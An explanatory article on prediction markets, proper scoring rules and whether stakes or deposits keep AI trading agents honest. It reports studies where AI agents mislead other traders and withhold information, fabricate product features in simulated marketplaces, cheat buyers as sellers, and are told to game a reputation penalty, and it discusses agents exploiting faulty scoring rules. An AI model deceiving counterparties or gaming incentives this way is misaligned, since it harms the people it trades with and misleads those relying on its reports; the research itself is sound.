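# Prediction markets and stakes as a way to align AI agents that trade alongside humans

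## Prediction markets, stakes and the AI agents that trade in them

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. People trade on elections, interest-rate decisions, football matches and much else. A contract's price moves with how likely traders think the event is, so journalists and researchers treat the price as a forecast. The two dominant exchanges are Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi is an American company supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and has an international exchange, which the CFTC does not regulate, and a newer American one, which it does. In April 2026 the international exchange was still about seven times the size of the American one, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*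 (2026).

Some traders in prediction markets are now AI agents, systems built on an AI model that place trades without a person approving each one. Supporters of prediction markets have long argued that people are more honest when they bet than when they answer a survey, because they lose money if they are wrong. If they are right, financial stakes might also keep an AI agent honest. The agent could bet on its claims, or there could be a deposit that is forfeited if it misbehaves. Whether this works depends on who gains or loses the money and whether that changes what the agent does.

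### One trade, from purchase to payout

An event contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Before the polls closed in the US midterm elections of November 2026, both exchanges gave the Democrats about a 75% chance of taking the Senate, as IBTimes UK's *Prediction Markets Continue to Grow in Prominence With the US Midterms* reports. Suppose a trader then bought 100 "yes" contracts at 75 cents each, for a total of $75. Someone had to take the other side by paying $25 for 100 "no" contracts, and the exchange held the combined $100.

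As results came in, the price rose to about 90 cents. She could have sold then for $90 and made $15. The Democrats won the Senate, so if she held on, the exchange paid her $100, and the holder of the "no" contracts got nothing. Fees would reduce each of these figures slightly. The exchange had no financial stake in who won, since it paid her out of money that the two traders had already put in. *SoK*, a survey of prediction-market designs (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), contrasts this with a bookmaker, who can quote odds without holding enough money to cover the payouts.

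A price of 75 cents can be read as a probability of 75% because a contract that pays $1 with that probability is worth 75 cents on average. A trader who thinks the probability is 85% values the contract at 85 cents and buys it for 75, while one who thinks it is 60% sells. The price settles when no trader with money available thinks it is wrong by enough to make trading worthwhile.

That reading is an approximation, because a price is not an average of what traders believe. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, note that the step from price to belief depends on how beliefs and money are spread among the traders. One rich trader with an odd opinion can affect the price more than a thousand poor ones. A market also has two prices at any moment, the most that a buyer offers and the least that a seller accepts, and the single number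 displayed is often their midpoint or the price of the last sale.

Still, the approximation has done well in markets where traders staked a lot of money. Crane and Strumpf compared Kalshi's prices with poll-based forecasts in the month before the 2024 US election. In the presidential race, the prices were more accurate than every forecast, both nationally and in the seven battleground states. The exception was 24 House districts, where a poll-based model was more accurate than the market. Kalshi opened contracts on those districts only six days before the vote, and traders put in under $250,000 altogether.

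Most trading now goes through an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell. A newcomer either accepts one of the offers or adds another and waits. The alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades from a pool of money, raising the price after each purchase and lowering it after each sale. It lets the first trader in an empty market trade at once, but whoever funded the pool can lose money. Polymarket used one before moving to an order book. Rahman and colleagues explain that one reason the design suits event contracts badly is that a contract can jump to $0 or $1 almost instantly when news breaks, and traders drain the pool before its funders can withdraw. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known automated market maker for prediction markets, and its payment rule is the basis of much of the theory about honest forecasts.

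Resolution is the decision about what happened, which determines who gets paid. Kalshi makes that decision itself. On Polymarket, a proposed outcome stands unless someone disputes it, in which case holders of a token called UMA vote.

### Bets and deposits

People use "stake" for two arrangements that work quite differently, and an argument that is sound for one can fail for the other.

The trader above made a bet, and the Senate result alone decided whether she won. Nobody had to judge her conduct. She could have won by picking her side with a coin toss, or lost despite reasoning perfectly, since someone who correctly gives an event a 75% chance and bets on it will lose one time in four.

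A slashable deposit is money or tokens that a participant hands over and gets back in full unless someone finds misconduct or error. In that case the system takes some or all of it, which is called slashing. Rahman and colleagues describe platforms that require a deposit of tokens from anyone proposing a new market. The market opens immediately, and reviewers can later remove it and slash the proposer. Deposits also back the token votes that settle disputed outcomes. Voters who sided with the final result earn a reward, while the others get no reward and may lose some of their tokens. The outcome supported by most of the tokens counts as correct, so a voter who reports the truth against a mistaken majority can lose tokens.

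So a bet needs an event whose outcome will become known, and a deposit needs somebody able to detect bad behavior and willing to act on it. A bet also rewards a trader for knowing more than the market, while a deposit on its own only deters misconduct. It deters less than its size suggests. If misconduct is discovered one time in ten, a trader with a $1,000 deposit weighs an expected loss of about $100 against the possible gain from cheating.

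### Who is behind an AI trader

Many programs that trade on these markets are not AI agents in the sense used here. A fixed trading bot follows rules its programmer wrote. It might buy a "yes" and a "no" whenever the two together cost less than $1, since the pair is certain to pay $1. Such trades require speed much more than judgment. Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that traders made roughly $40 million on Polymarket from inconsistent prices.

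An agent built on a language model reads text and decides what to do. The benchmark *Prediction Arena* (2026), for example, has AI models trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, each agent can buy either side of a market, search the web for news and other people's forecasts, and keep notes for later rounds of trading. On Polymarket, it also has to search the whole site for trading opportunities.

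The distinction matters for honesty because a language-model agent can state one probability and place a trade that implies another, and nobody can read its reasons from its parameters as they could from a short program. The bot that buys cheap pairs doesn't estimate the event's probability, so it has no estimate to misreport, and anyone who reads its code can tell what it will do.

Polystrat, an agent that the company Valory launched on Polymarket in February 2026, shows how many parties can be involved in a single trade by an AI agent. The main public account of it is a March 2026 CoinDesk article, *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, based largely on an interview with Valory's chief executive, David Minarsch. Polystrat's forecasts draw on general-purpose language models, whose developers typically earn the same fee whether a trade wins or loses. Valory builds these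 models into its own workflows, which it calls prediction tools. Minarsch considers the tools essential and said that simply prompting an off-the-shelf model about a market usually does no better than a coin flip. The user owns the agent, keeps custody of the funds, and chooses the strategy and risk tolerance. The user is therefore the operator, the party that supplies the money and keeps the profits. The counterparty to each trade may be a person or another program.

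The model owns nothing in the market, so a losing trade reduces the user's balance and doesn't change the model unless someone later trains it on the result.

The separation is clearer at a larger scale. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) documents 3,505 accounts that users funded with real cryptocurrency and that agents traded for 21 days in February and March 2026. These agents traded twelve memecoins rather than event contracts, but the division of roles is the same. Users supplied the capital, settings and written strategy instructions. One model, Qwen3-235B, made the decisions in every account, over 7.5 million calls. When an account lost money, its user bore the loss, and the same model kept trading in the other 3,504 accounts.

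The humans these agents trade against range from hobbyists to hedge funds. Kalshi told Fortune that institutions traded $26.3 billion through 822 accounts on the exchange in October 2026, up from $622.7 million in April. Those figures exclude market makers, the firms that quote prices to both buyers and sellers. In the same article, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026), the Dartmouth economist Eric Zitzewitz says that some institutions make markets, some take the other side of customers' combination bets, and some trade against small traders' tendency to overpay for long shots.

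Small traders seem to do worse. In November 2026, investigators for the New York City Council reported preliminary findings that individual accounts had highly disproportionate net losses compared with institutional ones (Gouker, 2026, *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*). Crane and Strumpf found something similar in Kalshi's 2024 election data, where people who made a single trade had the lowest returns of any group and those who made more than 5,000 had the highest. An AI agent in these markets may therefore be competing with professionals or taking money from amateurs, and its profit alone does not show which.

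### How large the markets are

Figures for the size of these markets quickly become outdated. Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) reports that the combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $2.0 billion in July 2025 to $53.0 billion in July 2026. The venture firm a16z crypto counted a record $123.6 billion across platforms for October 2026, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026).

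That headline number counts every contract at the $1 it might pay. Traders actually paid $22.7 billion in October, or about 18 cents per dollar of face value. The low average fits the popularity of parlays, which pay only if several things all happen and so are usually cheap. About $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion in third-quarter volume involved parlays (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*). The a16z crypto report also counted $3.1 billion in open positions and 644 million trades in October, or around $35 in cash per trade.

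Little of this trading is forecasting that a government or a researcher would want to consult. Sports and combination contracts made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, 2026, and finance and economics together made up less than 1%, according to figures that Chernikova cites. Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) found $2.7 billion of trading on the midterms, spread over about 34,000 markets, an average of about $79,000 each. A few big contests raise that average, with markets on Congress as a whole taking $806 million. Many of the other markets were so thinly traded that fairly small sums could affect them, and a thin market offers little money to anyone, human or AI, for correcting a bad price.

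### How many of the traders are AI

Nobody seems to have a good measurement of how common AI agents are on prediction markets. The widely repeated figure, that AI agents trade through more than 30% of Polymarket wallets, comes from the analytics platform LayerHub. The CoinDesk article that reports it does not explain how LayerHub distinguished agents from fixed bots or fast humans.

Even if the count is right, it counts wallets rather than traders. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), which draws on 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million wallets, points out that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one. An operator running a fleet of agents could easily account for hundreds. The count also doesn't measure money, since a wallet counts once whether it trades ten dollars or ten million. With a 30% share of wallets, AI agents could be handling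 most of the money on the exchange or almost none of it.

Academic datasets have not settled the matter, because a blockchain records the time, price and wallets of each trade but not what made the decision. Crane and Strumpf's Kalshi data come closest to measuring automation. Over 33 days, traders with more than 5,000 trades each accounted for 79% of the volume. They averaged more than 150 trades a day, which suggests they used software. But the data are from 2024, and ordinary bots following fixed rules could explain all of this activity.

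Valory's claims for Polystrat deserve similar caution. The company reported more than 4,200 trades in roughly the first month, with single-trade returns as high as 376%. It also said that over 37% of its agents made a profit, compared with less than half that share of human traders. Any 21-cent contract returns 376% when it wins, so that figure shows only that a bet on an unlikely outcome won. The share of agents in profit is more informative but still weak evidence, because it leaves out the size of the gains and losses and covers only about a month. An agent that buys only 95-cent contracts will usually be ahead until one of them loses. Minarsch also put the accuracy of Valory's prediction tools at up to 70% and higher, but that does not guarantee a profit, since a trader who is right 70% of the time loses money on average when paying 80 cents a contract.

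AI agents are trading with real money, much of it belonging to users who do not choose the individual trades. A person who bets usually forms the belief, places the trade and bears any loss, and the argument that markets produce honest forecasts relies on this. With an AI agent, a model forms the forecast and someone else bears the loss. Does paying for accuracy make such an agent honest, and does it work as well as it does for a person?

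## Why a market pays for an honest probability

Suppose a company wants to know whether a product will launch on time, and one engineer knows the most about it. The company could ask her, but she may have reasons to sound optimistic. It could instead pay her according to how well her stated probability matches what happens. A prediction market extends this arrangement from one forecaster to many.

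### Paying one forecaster

The obvious way to pay the forecaster rewards her for exaggerating. Suppose she believes the chance of an on-time launch is 70%, and the company pays her $100 times the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she says 70%, she expects 0.7 × $70 + 0.3 × $30 = $58. If she says 100%, she expects 0.7 × $100 = $70. Under this formula, anyone who thinks an outcome is more than 50% likely does best by claiming to be certain of it.

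A payment formula of this kind is a scoring rule. A rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the largest expected payment can do no better than report the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. Two strictly proper rules are in wide use. For an event that either happens or doesn't, with r the reported probability:

- The logarithmic rule pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't.
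- The quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. Forecasters often use it in reverse, as a penalty called the Brier score, where lower is better.

A payer can multiply either rule by a positive amount of money or add a fixed fee without changing the best report.

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r, her expected payment under the quadratic rule is 1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r², which equals 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². Her report affects only the last term, which reduces her payment unless r = p, so she does best by reporting her belief. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected payment is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so her expected payment is again highest at r = p.

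There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a general recipe from the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery. The recipe starts with any curve that bends upward everywhere over the range of probabilities. The forecaster's report selects the straight line that touches the curve at the reported probability, and her expected payment is the height of that line at her true belief. Each line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so her expected payment is highest when she reports her true belief.

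### From one forecaster to a market

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) turns scoring rules into a market by letting anyone replace the current probability with a new one. When the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of her own report minus the score of the report she replaced. She can't affect the score of the earlier report, so she still does best by reporting what she believes. If she agrees with the current probability, she can leave it alone and risk nothing.

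Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the market's sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the final and first reports, no matter how many people trade. The sponsor expects to lose money in exchange for the information.

In practice traders buy contracts from an automated market maker. With the logarithmic rule, the program keeps track of

C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(q_i / b)),

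where q_i is the number of contracts it has sold on outcome i, and b is a number the sponsor chooses. A larger b means that a trader must spend more to move the price. A purchase costs the resulting increase in C, and the price of outcome i is exp(q_i / b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes.

In a market with two outcomes and b = 100, the price of "yes" is 0.50 before anyone trades. A trader believes the probability is 0.70. To bring the price to 0.70, she buys 100 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 84.73 contracts, which costs $51.08. If the event happens, she collects $84.73, a profit of $33.65. If it doesn't, she loses the $51.08. Her expected profit is 0.7 × $33.65 − 0.3 × $51.08 = $8.23.

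| Price she moves to | Contracts bought | Cost, and loss if "no" | Profit if "yes" | Expected profit at a belief of 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 40.5 | $22.31 | $18.23 | $6.07 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | $51.08 | $33.65 | $8.23 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | $91.63 | $47.00 | $5.41 |
| 0.90 | 219.7 | $160.94 | $58.78 | −$7.14 |

Each contract costs a little more than the last. Until the price reaches 70 cents, she pays less than she thinks a contract is worth, and after that she overpays. The sponsor's loss in this market can't exceed 100 × ln 2, or $69.31.

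The incentive is weak when the price is close to what a trader believes. Exaggerating slightly, by moving the price to 0.75, would cost this trader only 64 cents of expected profit. Small corrections also pay little. Someone who finds the price at 0.50 and believes the probability is 0.55 expects to make 50 cents, which may not cover the cost of the research.

Kalshi and Polymarket mostly use order books, where the guarantee is weaker. A trader who accepts standing offers still has reason to buy every contract priced below the probability she believes, and then stop. But an order book has no sponsor paying for information. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) cites a known theoretical result that if all traders are rational, risk-neutral and start from the same assumptions, nobody trades in an unsubsidized market, because an offer to sell suggests that the seller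 knows something. Real exchanges avoid this because some people trade for other reasons. Even so, a trader with information that nobody else has profits more by trading on it gradually than by revealing it all at once.

### The argument that markets align their traders

The claim that a market gives traders a reason to be honest with the people who read its prices depends on six premises:

1. The trader responds to the payoff, choosing the trade with the highest expected profit.
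2. The loss falls on whoever decides what to trade.
3. The outcome becomes known.
4. The trader's report does not change the outcome.
5. The trader has no outside interest that outweighs the bet.
6. Whoever settles the market judges the outcome correctly.

If all of these hold and the trader will not trade again, her most profitable move is to bring the price to the probability she believes.

The algebra of scoring rules proves that this conclusion follows from its premises, but it doesn't show that the premises are true. In the worked example, a trader who moves the price to 0.90 instead of 0.70 gives up $15.37 in expected profit, so anyone who would pay $16 to have the market display 90% has a reason to lie. If the people who settle the market get one ruling in ten wrong, whichever way the event turned out, a trader who believes 70% should move the price to 66%, because she is paid for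 predicting the ruling. And a widely read forecast of a bank run can help cause one, in which case the forecast partly determines the outcome it is meant to predict.

With an AI agent, the first two premises apply to different parties, because the model picks the trade and the user bears the loss. The argument could still work indirectly. Users who lose money can switch to a different model, and developers can train models on trading results, so agents that trade on good estimates may become more common over time. But then the incentive acts on the people who select and train the agents, and it works more slowly than it does on a person who loses $51 of her own.

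### Honest, accurate, and honest in general

A reported probability is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes, and accurate if it matches how often such events happen. A scoring rule pays for both, but only honesty is the forecaster's choice, because accuracy takes knowledge.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), small language models in a simulated market were typically 90% to 100% confident in their answers, but a single model answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Suppose such an agent sincerely believes its answer has a 0.95 probability of being right, and moves the price in the market above from 0.50 to 0.95. Its report is honest, but if its answers are right 70% of the time, it loses about $24 per question on average. These losses reduce its influence on later prices but don't make its beliefs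 more accurate.

An accurate price also requires that traders' errors be largely independent and that the traders not collude. If one person overestimates a probability and another underestimates it, their trades tend to cancel out, but if everyone makes the same mistake, the price will reflect it even when they are all honest. Begin and colleagues found that copies of one model tend to be wrong on the same questions.

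Traders also have to learn from each other's trades, which can be difficult. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this with groups of three AI agents trading under the logarithmic rule. Each agent received part of the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question, and together they had all of it. A theorem by Michael Ostrovsky implies that for questions of this type, rational traders should eventually bring the price to the right answer in every equilibrium.

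In the easiest version, each agent learned one of three facts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two of the facts were true. An agent who saw the first trade could work out what the first trader knew, and the median market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1. In the hardest version, each agent saw two facts, each of the other agents was missing one of them, and agents had to draw conclusions from the price staying the same. The median fell to 0.50, no better than a coin toss, and a market can fail this way even if nobody lies. Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better on the three easier versions but no better on the hardest, where their markets more often ended near 0.50 and less often gave the wrong answer a high probability.

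Paying an agent for an honest probability on one question also doesn't make it honest in general, and it may still have no reason to be honest in what it tells other traders. Galanis let some of the agents post public comments, which had no direct effect on their pay, and compared the comments with the private notes the agents wrote for their own later use. In 99% of markets the agents on average held information back, posting comments that were much shorter than their private notes and different in content. Some agents also misled the others about what they had seen, and they did so more often after reading how earlier markets had turned out.

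The loss that developers use to train large language models is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. A model that predicts the next word of a text has therefore been trained extensively under a strictly proper scoring rule. But the rule rewards the model for predicting what people write, including their false statements, so this training does not guarantee that it will tell a user the truth.

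### Aversion to risk

The proofs above assume that the trader cares only about her average profit. Most people also dislike risk, so they stop trading before the price reaches their belief. Suppose the trader in the example has $100 in total and logarithmic utility, meaning that doubling her money would help her as much as halving it would hurt. She still believes 0.70, but she stops buying at about 0.60 because buying more would put too much of her money at risk. With $1,000, she would keep buying until the price reached about 0.68. Someone who reads 0.60 as her belief will be wrong, although she hasn't tried to mislead anyone.

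The standard way to correct for risk aversion is to pay forecasters in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. A forecaster wants the best chance of winning no matter how cautious she is, so she tries to maximize her expected number of tickets.

Recent AI models seem less prone to this than people are. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15, and estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent. It was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, which is cautious, and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which their method counts as fully risk-neutral. They think newer models more often just calculate the expected value and pick the larger option. Claude Opus 5 was a cautious exception, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to choose. These were hypothetical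 gambles at even odds, and the researchers warn that such answers may not predict what a model does as an agent.

An operator can also restore an agent's caution by instructing it to avoid risk. In pilot runs for *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.2 and assigned a low risk tolerance rarely entered the market and kept most or all of their money elsewhere. Operators have good reason to give such instructions, because a risk-neutral agent will stake half of a user's savings on a modest edge, even though its trades reveal its beliefs most fully.

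### Faulty rules and contests

Designers sometimes pick a scoring rule that isn't proper, and the mistake can be hard to spot. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found such a rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, then multiplied that average by the share of the time that she had a forecast standing. If a question closed early, the site counted only the days up to the close.

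Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no." If the event happens, the forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports r for the first two weeks and zero afterward therefore wants to minimize 0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r². The best r is 74%, even though the forecaster believes 10%. Sempere and Lawsen show that a 1% belief can lead to a report of nearly 100%. The fix is to weight each day by the planned length of the question, even if it closes early.

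Good Judgment, the company behind the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had already raised the problem during a US government forecasting tournament, but the other participants voted to keep the rule. Its professional forecasters use a separate platform with a proper scoring rule.

A proper scoring rule on each question can still produce bad incentives over a set of questions. If a site ranks people by their average Brier score, a forecaster who averages 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%. Even if she knows the probability exactly, her expected score on such a question is above 0.09, which would make her average worse.

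Contests that reward only the top few create a different problem, because an unusual forecast that happens to be right is a good way to beat the other forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament between a perfect forecaster, who knew the true odds, and 30 less skilled rivals. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters answered 0% or 100% at random on the question closest to 50%. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly. With more questions, luck matters less, so forecasters have less incentive to distort their answers.

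Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, nine of the ten highest-ranked forecasters had commented on at most 21% of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had been commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realizing it was better not to share.

AI agents are probably more prone than people to exploit a faulty scoring rule, at least if developers train them on the score. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that human forecasters were gaming Good Judgment Open on purpose, but suggest that people can drift toward whatever a rule rewards, through feedback or because those who happen to do it rise in the rankings. Training reinforces rewarded behavior by design and over far more rounds. A model that has only read the rules in its prompt is under much less pressure to exploit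 them, and may never notice the loophole.

In a contest, an operator of AI agents is a bigger worry than a human entrant. A person who enters once can gamble on only one set of exaggerated forecasts, but an operator can enter 20 agents that exaggerate in different directions and then advertise the one that wins. An ordinary market gives traders less reason to exaggerate because it pays for each trade regardless of the trader's rank. But developers again have a reason to exaggerate when they compete for first place on a leaderboard of trading profits.

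### Bluffing and waiting

Hanson's rule guarantees honesty only on a trader's last trade. Someone who will trade again may gain by misleading the others first, or by waiting until they have traded.

In an example from Chen, Hanson and colleagues, Alice and Bob each see the result of their own coin toss, and a contract pays $1 if both coins came up heads. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. The coins are fair, so the price starts at 0.25, and we again set b = 100.

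Suppose Alice sees tails, so she knows the contract is worthless. If she honestly drives the price to zero, she makes $28.77. She can instead bluff by buying until the price reaches 0.50, as though she had seen heads. This costs her $40.55. If Bob also has tails, he sends the price to zero and she loses that money. But if he has heads and believes her, he will think the contract is certain to pay and might push the price to 0.99. She can then sell until the price reaches zero, for a gain of $460.52. Averaged over Bob's two possible tosses, the bluff earns her about $190.

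Bob should expect this. If Alice's only choices on her first trade are to be honest or to pretend she has heads, then in equilibrium she bluffs one time in three when she has tails, and Bob raises the price only to 0.75. Bluffing and honesty then both earn her $28.77 on average. The price is still misleading after her first trade, because when it stands at 0.50, the real chance of two heads is 37.5%.

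Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' information is related. Chen and colleagues contrast the coin example with a market on whether a factory used poor materials, where each trader is a customer who knows whether their own purchase broke. Each customer has separate evidence of the same hidden fact. The only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity, and a trader who waits loses profit to whoever trades first. In the coin example, the two tosses are independent but jointly decide the outcome, so on average each is worth more to someone who also knows the other. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) identifies this complementarity as the motive for bluffing. Information about elections can be complementary too, if each trader knows how a different group will vote. Chen and colleagues propose paying less for later trades, so that waiting reduces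 a trader's profit. They prove that the price then approaches the fully informed price at an exponential rate.

The AI agents Galanis tested were bad at this kind of deception. Telling them to maximize their profit over all rounds, instead of just the current one, made no detectable difference to the market's accuracy. An agent that planned ahead would become truthful once lying was no longer useful. The agents' comments became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, but this happened even in nine-round markets, where trading continued after rounds 3 and 6. The agents who traded first and second also didn't become more truthful on their own last turns. Galanis concludes that the agents couldn't plan ahead, a limitation that will probably fade as models get better at long tasks.

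An operator with several accounts can bluff without any planning by the model. The proof that a trader's last trade is honest assumes that each trader is a separate person with separate money. If one operator controls two agents, the first can mislead the market with its only trade, and the second can collect the profit.

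## Whether AI agents respond to payoffs

A market gives a trader a reason to be honest only if gains and losses affect what the trader does. An AI agent has no use for money, but a payoff can still affect its behavior in three ways.

The operator keeps the profits, and can respond to a loss by rewriting the agent's instructions, switching to another model or closing the account. A developer can also use profit or a forecasting score as the reward in training, which changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more common, whether or not the model cares about the score. A deployed model's parameters stay the same, but it may choose differently because it has read a prompt saying that it stands to gain or lose, or a record of its past results.

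A deposit meant to stop a deployed agent from cheating in the short term has to work mainly through the prompt, because retraining takes time and operators don't watch every decision.

### A penalty that agents ignored until a note pointed it out

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested whether prompts could keep AI models honest in a simulated online marketplace. The models acted as merchants and wrote listings for products from real brand catalogs, competing for buyers who preferred listings with more attractive features. Each merchant saw only some of a product's true features, so it could leave the rest out, guess them correctly or make something up. Under competitive pressure, four models instructed to be honest had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%, measured as the share of added features that the catalog did not support.

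Rewording the instruction didn't help much. Of six versions, only an explicit warning about damage to the merchant's reputation made a large difference, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rates were still 48% and 43%.

A platform would like to punish liars, but it often can't check whether a product is really waterproof. It does see complaints, though some come from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that uses complaints alone:

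P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

P is the amount the merchant's reputation falls, D is the complaint rate, and r is the current reputation, from 0 to 1, which the merchant sees as a star rating. The platform chooses c, the overall severity. The threshold τ, set at 7.5% in the simulation, exempts the complaints that an honest merchant would get anyway, which were about 5%. The λ term increases the penalty for well-rated merchants, because buyers scrutinize a trusted seller less and so complain less about the same lie. With λ at 3.6 and a complaint rate of 20%, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 0.575c, and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.35c. A lower reputation brings fewer buyers in later rounds.

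The experiment compared merchants who faced this penalty with merchants whose reputation stayed high even when they lied. Both groups received a neutral note at the same points in the game, in case an interruption alone changed their behavior. The penalty made almost no difference. Merchants saw their star ratings drop and kept fabricating at about the same rate.

Another group of merchants faced the penalty and received a different note after any round in which their reputation had fallen. It reminded them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them, but didn't mention honesty. The lesson stayed in each merchant's memory for the rest of the run. These merchants fabricated less than those who could lie without penalty, by 57 to 62 percentage points for the open-weight models Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B and by 17 to 34 points for the two closed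 models. Without the memory, merchants started fabricating again once their ratings recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, since merchants refrained from lying only when it cost them sales. But in one of their variations, the note appeared in every round, and merchants became honest even where lying carried no penalty. So the wording of the note probably explains much of the effect, and the penalty may matter mostly because it determines when the merchant reads the note. A cleaner test would give the same note at the same moments to merchants who had lost nothing.

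Explaining the incentive wasn't enough either. When the prompt described in every round how fabrication lowers reputation, which in turn lowers sales, the models often wrote about correcting themselves, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50%. With the note, it was between 6% and 31%.

The models were also bad at gaming the penalty. Yang and colleagues told them to lie but stay just under the threshold. An agent that calculated perfectly could do this while misleading only about 2% of buyers. The models overshot, with fabrication rates of 47% to 77%, and their reputations collapsed. All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at this.

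The penalty protected buyers even when a merchant ignored it, because badly rated merchants sold less. A prediction market has a similar safeguard, since a trader who keeps losing has less money to move prices. But the merchants in this experiment could not escape a bad reputation by opening a new account.

### Sellers that cheat when it pays

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied a market for credence goods, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as with car repairs. GPT-5.1 played every role. Four sellers competed for four buyers, and each buyer's problem was equally likely to be small or big. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and fixed both kinds. A buyer gained $10 if the treatment worked and got $1.60 for staying out of the market.

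In one version, the seller had to charge the posted price of the treatment it gave, so a careful buyer could predict a seller's behavior from its markups. A seller that charges $4 and $7 makes $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the expensive one, so a profit-maximizing seller would give everyone the cheap one. Half of its buyers would still have their problem, and the average buyer would gain 0.5 × $10 − $4 = $1, which is worse than staying out. Sellers with no stated objective charged these prices on average, and every buyer still bought.

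Sellers instructed to maximize their own payoff charged $5 and $9 on average for the two treatments, a markup of $3 on each. With equal markups they had nothing to gain by cheating, but no buyers came. The buyers apparently reacted to the high prices and ignored the incentives the markups created. They weren't entirely wrong to stay away, since these sellers still intended to cheat widely, even though their average prices gave them no reason to.

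Erlei and Meub also ran the market for 16 rounds and compared the results with those of a 2011 experiment on people by the economists Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The table gives the share of big problems for which sellers chose the cheap treatment.

| Sellers | No safeguards | Buyers can recognize each seller | Price must match treatment | Both safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
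| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, maximize own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, maximize joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Among people, the two safeguards together halved this kind of cheating. They barely affected GPT-5.1, but a single sentence in the prompt changed it from nearly always cheating to nearly never cheating. The selfish sellers may have been right to ignore the safeguards, because buyers kept returning to sellers that had cheated them as long as prices were low, so cheating stayed profitable.

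An operator can decide how much a payoff matters to an agent through its instructions. Sellers instructed to care about the joint payoff set prices so low that they lost money on average. A fine might do little to deter such an agent, but it might also be unnecessary.

### Telling the truth when the rules reward it

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), agents look much more like the rational traders of economic theory. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash represented applicants for jobs, schools or nurseries, with five applicants for five places. Each agent knew its own true preferences and everyone else's, and submitted a ranking that could misstate its own. A fixed procedure then turned the rankings into assignments.

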